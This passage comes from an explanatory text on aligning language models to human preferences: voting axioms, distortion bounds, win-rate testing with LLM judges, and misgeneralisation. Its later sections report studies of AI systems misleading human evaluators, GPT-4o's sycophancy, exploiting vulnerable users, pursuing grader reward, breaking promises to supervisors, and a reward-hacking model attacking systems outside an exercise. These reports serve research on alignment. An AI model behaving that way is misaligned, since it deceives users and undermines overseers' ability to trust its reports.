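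Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, impose the axioms directly. They add an adjustment to each answer's linear reward, and use linear programming to find the smallest adjustments that make the rewards match every unanimous preference and every majority preference between two answers. If the majority preferences form cycles, the method drops enough of them to break the cycles, but never drops a unanimous preference. The paper also identifies an incorrect but easily corrected parameter value in Ge and colleagues' proof.

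The adjusted rewards satisfy all four axioms that Xiao and colleagues consider, but a new answer has no adjustment, so the developer can score it only with the linear part. A second version of the method therefore also penalises mistakes in the linear part. On a dataset with labels from individual annotators, the linear reward had 16% fewer violations than Bradley–Terry fitting.

### Axioms that conflict

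No method can have every attractive property. For example, a method that must pick one winner and follows the majority whenever there are two answers must sometimes change its winner when a losing answer is removed. The three annotators from earlier rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If the method picks A, removing B changes the winner to C, which beats A by two votes to one. The same problem arises if it picks B or C, because each answer loses to one of the others.

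Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result in 1951. When people can rank three or more options in any order, no method that turns their rankings into a group ranking can satisfy Pareto optimality, avoid giving one person complete control, and make the group's order of any two options depend only on how people rank those two. The last condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Borda count violates it, which is why answer C could affect the order of A and B.

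Nash learning avoids some of this because it doesn't have to pick one winner. For the three annotators, it produces each answer a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues add that, without a penalty, exact copies of an answer don't affect Nash learning, though near-copies can.

Majority axioms can also conflict with doing the most good on average. In the antidepressant example, suppose the 60% value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and the 40% value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. The average value is then 0.94 for B and 0.6 for A. If the 60% instead value B at 0.1, and the 40% value C at 0.9 and A at 0.8, with the other values unchanged, the averages are 0.46 for B and 0.92 for A. Each group's ranking is the same in both cases, so pairwise majority consistency requires ranking A first in both.

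### How much average benefit the votes can hide

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how badly a method can do on average benefit. They assume that each user values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to Bradley–Terry, using their own values. As before, $k$ measures reliability; the paper writes it as $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any allowed policy could achieve to the average value the trained policy achieves, so the best possible distortion is 1.

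Random mistakes are useful here because people make more of them when they care less. With $k = 4.6$, a user has a 99% chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0. In the first version of the antidepressant example, the 60% who prefer A do so only slightly, so many of them vote for B by mistake, and B beats A 63% of the time. In the second version, A wins 70% of the time, so the better answer now wins more often in both versions.

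They can't always do so. Suppose 19% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 81% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With $k = 4.6$, every pair of answers splits almost exactly 50–50. The special answer has an average value of 0.19 and the others only 0.08, but nobody can tell from the votes which answer is special. Gölz and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that if each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

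$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

At $k = 4.6$ this is about 2.34.

Nash learning achieves exactly this limit, for any reference policy and any limit on the KL divergence. The proof is short. Write $U(\pi)$ for a policy's average value to users. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, with slope $\tfrac14$, and flattens as preferences get stronger. It follows that for any two policies

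$$P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi') - \tfrac12 \;\le\; k\Big(\tfrac14\,U(\pi) - \ell\,U(\pi')\Big), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(k)-\tfrac12}{k}$$

Let $\pi$ be the Nash policy and $\pi'$ the policy with the highest average value. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any allowed policy, so the left side is at least zero. Rearranging gives $U(\pi')/U(\pi) \le 1/(4\ell)$, which is the formula above. At $k = 4.6$, Nash learning therefore guarantees at least 43% of the best possible average value.

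RLHF and DPO have much worse guarantees. Without a KL limit, their worst-case distortion is at least about $k$ when $k$ is large, which is twice that of Nash learning. It is at most the square of the formula's value, or 5.5 at $k = 4.6$. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially with $k$. If the two answers in each comparison don't come independently from the same source, the distortion has no upper limit.

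For an example of the exponential case, let $k = 4.6$, and suppose 96% of users value answer A at 0.22, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 4% value only B, at 1. Almost all the comparisons involve C, but the reference policy hardly ever writes C, and the KL limit prevents the trained policy from writing it much more often, so the trained policy can effectively choose only between A and B. Against C, A wins 4.6% of the time and B wins 4.9%, so RLHF gives B the higher score and the trained policy writes B nearly every time, even though B's average value is 0.04 and A's is 0.21. A would beat B 70% of the time in a direct comparison, but the data contain very few such comparisons.

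This example requires the comparisons to come from a very different source than the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether RLHF can do so badly when the reference policy writes the answers that people compare, which is closer to common practice. The bounds are therefore a good reason to match the comparisons to the reference policy, but weaker evidence that RLHF does badly when the two already match.

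Typical results are also much better than the worst case, at least on small problems. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Even for the worst-served group, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28.

But a guarantee for the whole population doesn't protect each group within it. Their own method lets the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to, and achieves the optimal bound for every group at once, even if the groups overlap. It reduced the worst group's distortion to 1.08. The developer has to name the groups before training and know each user's membership, and small groups need more data. Different users also get different answers, which is fine for preferences about coffee but not for facts about drug interactions.

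### Consistency when annotators differ

All of these distortion results take average value as the goal, a choice Shirali and colleagues argue for. Comparisons fix the Bradley–Terry scores of each type of person only up to a constant, so they look for ways of combining the types' scores that rank answers the same way whatever those constants are. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums qualify, and the average is the one that treats everyone equally. This rules out maximising the score of the worst-off type, but only because comparisons don't contain enough information for that goal. A company that cares most about its worst-served users could collect other information.

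Comparisons from anonymous annotators don't contain enough information to recover users' average scores either. Suppose half of users score one answer 3 points above another and half score it 1 point below, so the average gap is 1. Under Bradley–Terry, the first group votes for that answer 95% of the time and the second group 27%, which is 61% overall. Fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to those votes gives a gap of only 0.45. The overall vote would be the same if every user had a gap of 0.45.

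Now suppose the developer knows each annotator's type and gets one label from every type on every pair. A consistent loss does exist, and it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds that a person picks $y_1$ are $e$ to the power of the score gap. Multiplying these odds across types gives

$$\log\frac{P(\text{all types pick } y_1)}{P(\text{all types pick } y_2)} = \sum_{u}\big(r_u(y_1) - r_u(y_2)\big)$$

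In the example, both types pick the first answer 25.6% of the time and the second 3.5%. The log of the ratio of these percentages is 2, the sum of 3 and −1. Dividing by the number of types gives the correct average of 1. The loss discards the other 71% of the data, where the types disagree. With ten types who find two answers equally good, it would discard 99.8%.

Shirali and colleagues prove that direct methods such as DPO cannot avoid this waste. If there are more than three types, any direct loss that is consistent for the policy with the best average reward must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. The theorem assumes that the loss depends on the prompt and answers only through the trained and reference policies' probabilities, as DPO's does. A developer can avoid the problem by fitting a separate reward model for each type, averaging the scores, and using the average to relabel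 the data before running DPO. This uses all the labels but requires training several reward models and telling the types apart.

They also tested the loss that uses only agreement, with simulated users who wanted long, short or medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO and from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model. These gains are modest, and the researchers knew the user types because they had defined them.

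Developers may not need to know the types in advance. With one comparison per person, they can't distinguish a population that finds two answers equally good from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the whole distribution of types, under some conditions on how rewards depend on an answer's features. So a dataset should at least record which labels came from the same annotator, which takes very little effort.

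### Whether the voters are right

None of these voting axioms depends on whether the voters are right. In the earlier ibuprofen example, the confident wrong answer beat both others. It is the Condorcet winner, so pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to rank it first. The Borda count, the Copeland rule and Nash learning without a penalty would all choose it. If every annotator missed the error, Pareto optimality would also require the model to rank the wrong answer higher.

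Ge and colleagues distinguish two situations that call for different methods. In the first, annotators are making noisy estimates of the same truth, and the aim is to recover it. In the second, they disagree because they have different values, and there may be no truth to recover. Voting axioms suit the second situation. In the first, the developer needs evidence about how accurate the annotators are, because more votes won't correct a shared mistake.

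The medical company should therefore sort its prompts before choosing a voting method. Clinicians can settle whether ibuprofen is safe with a particular drug, and no vote should overrule them. How firmly to urge someone to call his prescriber is a different kind of question, because all three answers could be medically accurate. For those prompts, the company should choose its axioms before it knows which answer they favour, so that it can't pick them to suit the answer it likes. Some prompts involve both kinds of question. The users who prefer B to A may put more weight on safety, or they may believe that stopping suddenly is more dangerous than the others think. In the second case, showing everyone the medical evidence before they vote could remove much of the disagreement.

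## Testing a trained model by win rate

A company can choose its objective carefully and still end up with a bad assistant, because proofs and axioms apply to an objective or an ideal policy rather than the trained model. The most common way to test the trained model is to measure its win rate against another model.

### Running the comparison

Suppose the company has trained its medical assistant with a new objective and wants to know whether the answers have improved. It would proceed like this:

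1. Choose prompts that resemble what people will ask and that played no part in training, such as 500 random questions from recent users.
2. Choose a competitor. To test the objective, the best choice is the same starting model trained on the same comparisons with the old objective, since any other difference could also explain a win.
3. Choose a judge, preferably one unrelated to the model under test, and write the question it will answer. "Which answer do you prefer?" and "Which answer is more accurate?" can have different winners.
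4. Generate one answer from each model for every prompt, hide which model wrote which, and put them in random order.
5. Count a win as 1, a tie as half and a loss as 0, and take the average.
6. Report the average with an interval for its uncertainty.

The company should settle the first three steps before it sees any verdicts. Otherwise it could try several competitors and report only the most favorable result.

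Say the new assistant wins 275 of the 500 comparisons and loses 225. Its win rate is 55%, with a 95% interval of

$$0.55 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.55\times 0.45}{500}} \approx 0.55 \pm 0.044$$

or roughly 51% to 59%. The interval just excludes 50%, so this judge probably does prefer the new assistant, though perhaps only slightly. Halving the interval's width would take 2,000 prompts.

The company was also a little lucky. If the true win rate is 55%, a test with 500 prompts gives a confidence interval that excludes 50% only about 61% of the time. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) calculates that detecting a 55% win rate 80% of the time takes 617 informative comparisons, even with a one-sided test. When developers compare two models by judging each against a third, they need between 1,012 and 1,372 prompts, because many prompts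 give both models the same verdict and so are uninformative. Arena-Hard-v2.0, a popular benchmark, has 750 prompts.

The interval covers only the chance variation in which prompts and answers the company sampled. It assumes that the prompts are independent, so using 500 rewordings of 50 questions would make it misleadingly narrow. It also describes a single training run, and a second run with a different random seed might produce a better or worse assistant. Zhang and Ranganath recommend training with several seeds for methods that optimise win rate directly.

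A win rate measures how often the judge prefers the assistant's answers, so a rate of 55% doesn't mean that they are 5% better. The assistant would score 55% if its answers were clearly better on a tenth of the prompts and the judge chose at random on the rest. It would also score 55% if it lost on all 20 emergencies in the sample and won 275 of the other 480 comparisons. The company should therefore report the win rate on emergencies separately.

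### How the competitor and the prompts change the number

In the earlier antidepressant example, 60% of users ranked the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% ranked them B, C, A. A model that always writes B wins every comparison against a competitor that always writes C, while a model that always writes A wins only 60%. A developer comparing these win rates would choose B, although 60% of users prefer A to B.

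Language models that act as judges can have circular preferences too. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) traces these cycles partly to the order in which the judge sees the answers. It also finds that rankings against a fixed competitor depend heavily on which competitor the developer picked.

To measure this effect, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used each of 22 models in turn as the competitor for the others, making more than 850,000 comparisons with five judges. They then compared the resulting rankings with people's votes on Chatbot Arena. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and Qwen3 32B as the competitor, about 21% of pairs of models were ranked in the opposite order from the human ranking. With o3, the strongest model in the set, as the competitor, about 34% were. o3 beat every other model on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt on which every model loses can't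 show which of them is better. A very weak competitor causes the same problem when every model beats it.

The choice of competitor mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a middling competitor for leaderboards, and a direct comparison when there is a natural baseline. The medical company's natural baseline is the assistant it already runs.

A model's win rate depends on the mix of prompts because few models are best at everything. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) uses a model of users' choices, fitted to 115,396 votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), to predict which of ten models' answers people would prefer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best single choice, but for 39% of prompts the average user would have preferred another model's answer. A test with a larger share of those prompts would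 have given Gemini a lower win rate.

Win rate also depends on whose preferences are counted. According to the fitted model, a system that picked one model's answer for each prompt would beat Gemini 54% of the time, and one that also took each user's tastes into account would beat it 65% of the time. The models the second system picked had lower benchmark scores on average, 63 against Gemini's 70. In another test, Fradkin and colleagues described a user's tastes to Gemini and asked it to match them. The fitted model predicted that these answers would beat Gemini's ordinary ones 68% of the time, although the descriptions gave it no new information about the subject. Users could benefit from this, but a developer shouldn't mistake it for an improvement in accuracy.

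### How far model judges agree with people

Paying people to judge thousands of answers is slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model instead, and check the model by measuring how often it agrees with people. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 model judges on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, which has 2,391 comparisons judged by people, the models agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time when people had a preference. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51.

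Norman and colleagues describe this as a fall of 33 to 41 points once chance is removed, but chance can't explain all of it. Kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. They put chance at about a third, because there are three possible verdicts, including a tie. With 85% agreement, that gives a kappa of 0.78, and they report about 0.48.

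The gap probably arises because the agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. If people called 20% of pairs ties, and a judge never called a tie but agreed with people on 85% of the other pairs, kappa would be about 0.47. So a large part of the gap may come from judges that pick a winner where people saw none. Those picks pull the win rate towards 50% if they are random, and bias it if they follow something like a confident tone. The average gap was smaller on the other two benchmarks, about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

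A judge's performance on one kind of question doesn't reliably predict its performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with people on 84% of MT-Bench pairs, close to the best judges, but picked the objectively correct answer on only 66% of JudgeBench's harder questions, where guessing would get about half. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 got about 96% of the JudgeBench questions right. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning, so some of the judges might do better in normal use. The medical company should still test its judge on medical answers rather than rely on its score from a chat benchmark.

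A judge model can also give consistent verdicts that depend on the order of the answers, which repeating the same test would never reveal. When Qwen 3 8B was given the same pair again, it almost always repeated its verdict, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But reversing the order of the answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs.

Showing the two answers in random order partly corrects for a judge's bias toward the first one. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first on 20% of prompts, and prefers the new assistant 60% of the time on the rest. If the new assistant's answer always comes first, its win rate is 68%. In random order it is 58%, which is fairer but still closer to 50% than the 60% it should be. Judging every pair in both orders, and counting a changed verdict as a tie worth half a win, also gives 58% but shows how often the order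 decided the result.

Other errors can favour one model whatever the order. Suppose clinicians check a sample of pairs and find that the judge picks the better answer 90% of the time when it is the new assistant's, but only 80% of the time when it is the competitor's, perhaps because the new assistant sounds more confident. Call these two rates $q_1$ and $q_0$. If the new assistant's answer is really better in a share $\theta$ of comparisons, its measured win rate is

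$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p - (1-q_0)}{q_1+q_0-1}$$

A measured win rate of 55% then corresponds to a true win rate of exactly 50%, so the judge's errors would explain the company's whole result. The correction also widens the interval from ±4.4 to about ±6.2 points, before allowing for uncertainty in the clinicians' two rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a bias-corrected estimate with confidence intervals. The correction can't be more accurate than the clinicians' verdicts.

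### Whether the judge responds to what matters

A measurement has construct validity if it tracks the property it is said to measure. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn this into a two-part test. The verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the property alone, and change when an edit changes the property. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees would pass the first part but fail the second.

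They applied the test to seven model judges, most of them small, which had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. The irrelevant edits changed a sentence's style, word order or formatting. The relevant ones made the claim cover more cases or sound more certain. Three human annotators determined which edits actually made a claim go beyond its evidence, because using a language model for this would have meant testing one model against another.

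The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed it after 31.9% of the relevant ones. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56.1% of the relevant edits. The edit they missed most often was the removal of a hedge, such as changing "this cream may help" to "this cream helps", which they caught 21% of the time. The company's statement requires its assistant to say how certain something is, so judges like these couldn't reliably tell whether the assistant had complied.

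These figures depend partly on how Chen and colleagues set each judge's cut-off. They required at least 90% of irrelevant edits to leave the verdict unchanged, and a strict cut-off also makes a judge miss more relevant edits. Larger judges, or judges of other properties, might do better. But the company can easily run the same kind of test. Clinicians could take good answers, change one dose or delete one warning, and check whether the verdict changes. They could also change only the layout and check that the verdict stays the same.

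A judge's agreement with human votes is weaker evidence of its validity than it looks. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that used an answer's length, punctuation, formatting and hedging words but couldn't follow its content. These correctly predicted 67.4% of 2,575 human votes from MT-Bench, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge that agrees with people 67% of the time may therefore be responding only to presentation. The judges that Norman and colleagues tested agreed with people more often than that, so they probably used the content.

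The result doesn't show that the voters ignored the content, since better answers may also be longer and better organised. It is also hard to remove the effect of length from a benchmark. RewardBench limits the length of its preferred answers so that judges can't score well by picking the longer one, but this makes picking the shorter one right 59.7% of the time.

### What people's votes reward

Human judges have some of the same problems. For *Search Arena* (2025), three experts reviewed 100 votes by users of AI search tools and agreed with them 68% of the time, excluding ties. The users weren't voting at random, but an expert would often have chosen differently.

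*Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures which traits Chatbot Arena votes encourage. Structured formatting had a strength of 0.17, length 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and confident statements 0.10. Acknowledging limitations or uncertainty had a strength of −0.05, which is a problem for a company that wants its assistant to admit uncertainty.

Fradkin and colleagues reached a more encouraging result from Arena votes. They estimated the effects of accuracy, length, formatting and tone together and found that users valued accuracy most, though users differed widely. But a language model scored the accuracy, and they assumed that a less accurate answer is never better, other things being equal, so they couldn't have found that voters reward errors. The two results may also be compatible. In Fradkin and colleagues' data, 40% of answers had a perfect accuracy score, so voters may often have had little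 difference in accuracy to notice. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports that the people behind Compar:IA, a French government-backed arena, describe its ranking as a measure of preference. A developer who reports a win rate from votes should describe it the same way.

Voters can't penalise an error they miss. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked a small set of conversations and found that, of the 12 answers with factual claims, nine contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most errors. Knowing the subject helped, though. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up.

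Some judges may not have a stable opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the annotators who answered most inconsistently from two preference datasets reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The company can check its judges' consistency by showing them some pairs twice.

### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

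*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on approval and correctness. The researchers trained models with RLHF and asked people to judge answers from before and after training, using 250 questions per task. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long story, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure approval and correctness separately.

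| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, reward made for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The evaluators put in at least as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on the stories and writing slightly more tests for the trained models' programs. The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers, for example with invented statistics, and at writing faulty programs that passed the few simple tests people tried.

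Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later tried to build on this work and found serious faults in the training, which they describe in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut stories of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to fewer than 500, which left too little information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story. When they supplied the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason step by step, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model but still cut the stories, accuracy stayed close to chance.

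Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated only one of the three cases and didn't repeat the human evaluation, but their result still badly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It does much less to weaken what the original experiment showed about testing. Whatever was wrong with the training, human evaluators approved of more answers after it, even though no more of them were correct. A developer who relied on approval would have reported an improvement and missed the faults in the code.

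*Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a similar pattern. After RLHF, the share of a model's answers that received the top rating rose sharply to more than 80%, but the model also used more misleading language. On political questions, its use of vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8% and its use of paltering (misleading people with true statements) by about 4.1%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

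OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. The model had become sycophantic, flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

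According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, were generally positive, including those of the model's behaviour. Results also looked good in the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model while OpenAI tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test for it before release. It released the model because users liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

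The users who tried the model in the A/B test probably did like its answers, and nothing in this account suggests that the test miscounted. But OpenAI wanted something else as well. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, so the A/B test partly measured the same approval that training had just increased.

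OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, and outsiders can't verify it. The company promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

### When a win rate is good evidence

A justification for a training objective is much weaker without a win rate or some other test of the trained model. A win rate measures the model that people will use, so it reflects any harm from limited data, unfinished training or a network that can't represent the optimum. It doesn't assume that answers have scores or that annotators follow Bradley–Terry, and it is well defined even when preferences are circular.

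Testing by win rate can also expose a failure that a correct theorem doesn't rule out. In Gopalan and colleagues' example with three possible answers, DPO made the policy worse even though DPO's consistency proof was sound. If the same annotators compared the two policies' answers, the DPO policy would beat the reference policy it started from only about 47% of the time. A developer who collected around 2,000 comparisons would have an 80% chance of detecting this, even without knowing why the theory had failed. Zhang and Ranganath also relied on measurements of trained models when they found that training directly on win rate gives disappointing results in practice.

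Ranking accuracy, the share of recorded pairs that a model puts in the right order, is easier to measure than win rate but a poor substitute for it. Zhang and Ranganath point to evidence that the two correlate little, and they suggest using win rates to decide which saved version of a DPO model to keep. A developer who does this needs new prompts for the final test. If ten versions are all exactly as good as the competitor and their errors are independent, the highest win rate among them will be about 53% on 500 prompts by luck alone.

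How much a win rate supports an objective depends mostly on whether the judges can recognise the intended behaviour. If the company asks a wide range of users, their votes are good evidence about how firmly the assistant should urge the man with the antidepressant to call his prescriber. For factual questions, such as whether ibuprofen is safe with a particular drug, the judges should be clinicians who have the time and references to check the answer.

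The company should still run the cases its clinicians wrote, even though the theorem singles out win rate. If users prefer the new assistant 55% of the time but it tells more people with chest pain to take an antacid, the company shouldn't release it, no matter how many prompts were in the test.

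## From a sound objective to behaviour outside training

Even if the company has a sound objective and its assistant does well on every training prompt, the assistant could still behave badly on prompts unlike those in training. The objective is an average over training prompts, so two policies that differ only on other prompts get the same score. The objective and the data together therefore leave several behaviours open, and something else determines which one the model learns.

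### Two rules that agree in training

The company's statement requires the assistant to send people to urgent care when delay could cause serious harm. If everyone in the training data who describes an emergency sounds frightened, and everyone with a minor complaint sounds calm, the assistant could learn to recognise either danger or fear.

| Message | In training? | Advice if it recognises danger | Advice if it recognises fear |
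|---|---|---|---|
| "Please help, my chest is being crushed and I can't breathe!" | Yes | Urgent care | Urgent care |
| "Any tips for a blocked nose?" | Yes | Home remedies | Home remedies |
| "Chest a bit heavy since lunch, cold sweat too. Which antacid is best?" | No | Urgent care | An antacid |
| "I'm terrified, this paper cut won't stop stinging!" | No | Home remedies | Urgent care |

Both rules have the same loss, and collecting more prompts of the same two kinds won't distinguish them. The KL penalty won't either, because it is also an average over training prompts. A separate reward model learns from comparisons on those prompts too, so it may have learned to reward urgent-care advice whenever someone sounds frightened. If the company holds out a random tenth of its data for testing, that tenth will contain no calm emergencies.

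A few calm emergencies in the data would make the fear rule's loss slightly higher. Suppose one comparison in 500 involves a calm emergency, and the model scores the required answer 1 point above the alternative when its rule is right and 1 point below when its rule is wrong. The logistic loss is 0.31 on a comparison the model gets right and 1.31 on one it gets wrong, so the fear rule's average loss is only 0.002 higher. Training could easily stop before removing a difference that small.

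Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation when the model stays competent in the new situation but pursues a different goal from the intended one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recounts the standard example, from Langosco et al. (2022). An agent in a video game earned its reward by collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing that, so the reward was sound, unlike in cases where a policy over-optimises a flawed reward model.

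Language models can also earn similar rewards in different ways. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters on conversations with simulated users, with a language model predicting how satisfied each user would be. Half of the users would respond well to harmful encouragement, and the prompts contained clues about which ones. After training, one model told a 23-year-old who hoped to work in fashion that smoking to stay thin was a smart idea, but offered a stressed new parent healthier ways to cope.

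The reward in this experiment was flawed because it measured satisfaction rather than benefit, but it didn't require any model to give harmful advice. On a life-coaching task, the Qwen1.5 models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters finished with similar rewards. The larger two of these encouraged harmful behaviour comparatively little, while the 4-billion-parameter model ended up encouraging it more than even the two smallest models in the family.

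Model size alone didn't predict the outcome either. Across the 11 models, larger ones tended to exploit vulnerable users less on the life-coaching task (a rank correlation of −0.84) but more when giving general advice (+0.81) or discussing politics (+0.72). Most of the safety benchmarks tested didn't predict which models would become harmful. The models were small and the users were simulated, so these correlations may not hold elsewhere, but a developer who knew only the final reward would have missed large differences in behaviour.

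### Whether a model pursues its reward

A model can also do well in training by working out what the grader rewards and supplying it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce models like this, even though training increases reward. Reward changes the model's parameters so that whatever preceded it becomes more likely, and this can happen without the model ever coming to value reward. Turner uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. A medical assistant of this kind would choose a useless answer that earned a thumbs-up over a useful one that didn't.

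One reply is that some systems plan by predicting the reward from each action, and those systems do aim at reward. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods that don't plan this way. Some readers also objected that few researchers had ever held the view the essay rejects, which Turner disputes. The most important reply is that the argument shows only that training *needn't* produce a reward optimizer. A policy that represents its grader and tries to please it will also score well, so the objective doesn't rule it out, and whether training produces it is an empirical question.

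Recent experiments suggest that it sometimes does. Højmark and colleagues describe a late training checkpoint of a model that was asked for a random odd number. The model also received stray text indicating that a grader would reward even numbers, and it answered 4.

To measure this tendency, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented articles and papers. For the first copy, the documents implied that graders reward a particular coding style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. For the second copy, the documents swapped the two preferences. The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies write in the first style. If the first copy does so 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Without the opposing authority, a model might adopt the grader's style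 simply because it inferred that users like it too.

They applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed near zero. Honesty followed the same pattern. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for the task. Whether it kept the promise depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

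The gap was also larger, as it should be, for a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to reward-hack, meaning to get reward by cheating instead of doing the task. It was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed much less for a second such model, though its developers also thought that model had learned to reward-hack less strongly. These results don't establish how o3 behaved after safety training, and the measure can't show whether a model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

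Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, went further and trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's training environments that they knew could be cheated. In simulated security exercises, the trained model attacked systems outside the exercise to get a better score, which the starting checkpoint never did. But it appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader and no rewarded way to misbehave. By Turner's definition, it looks a lot like a reward optimizer.

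Its graders were faulty, but Højmark and colleagues argue that even a perfect grader wouldn't be enough to avoid the problem. If the company's grader catches every false statement, an assistant that tells the truth to inform people and one that tells the truth to satisfy the grader will give the same answers throughout training, but they may behave differently once nobody is grading.

### The same reward with a different framing

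The context in which a model receives a reward also affects what it learns. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training environments where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and then also misbehaved on tests unrelated to programming.

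Inoculation prompting was one of the remedies that worked. The training prompt tells the model that the cheat is acceptable in this exercise. The model can still cheat and be rewarded for it, but the misbehaviour spreads much less. A plausible explanation is that permission makes cheating consistent with the model's instructions, so the model is no longer practising breaking rules when it cheats. The reward function is the same with or without the permission, so analysing that function could not have predicted the difference.

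How far cheating spreads without inoculation is less certain. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. When the prompt described the cheats but asked the model not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most settings. When the models had learned about the cheats only from earlier training documents, the two Olmo models cheated and the two GPT-OSS models didn't. Misbehaviour elsewhere was inconsistent even among the models that cheated:

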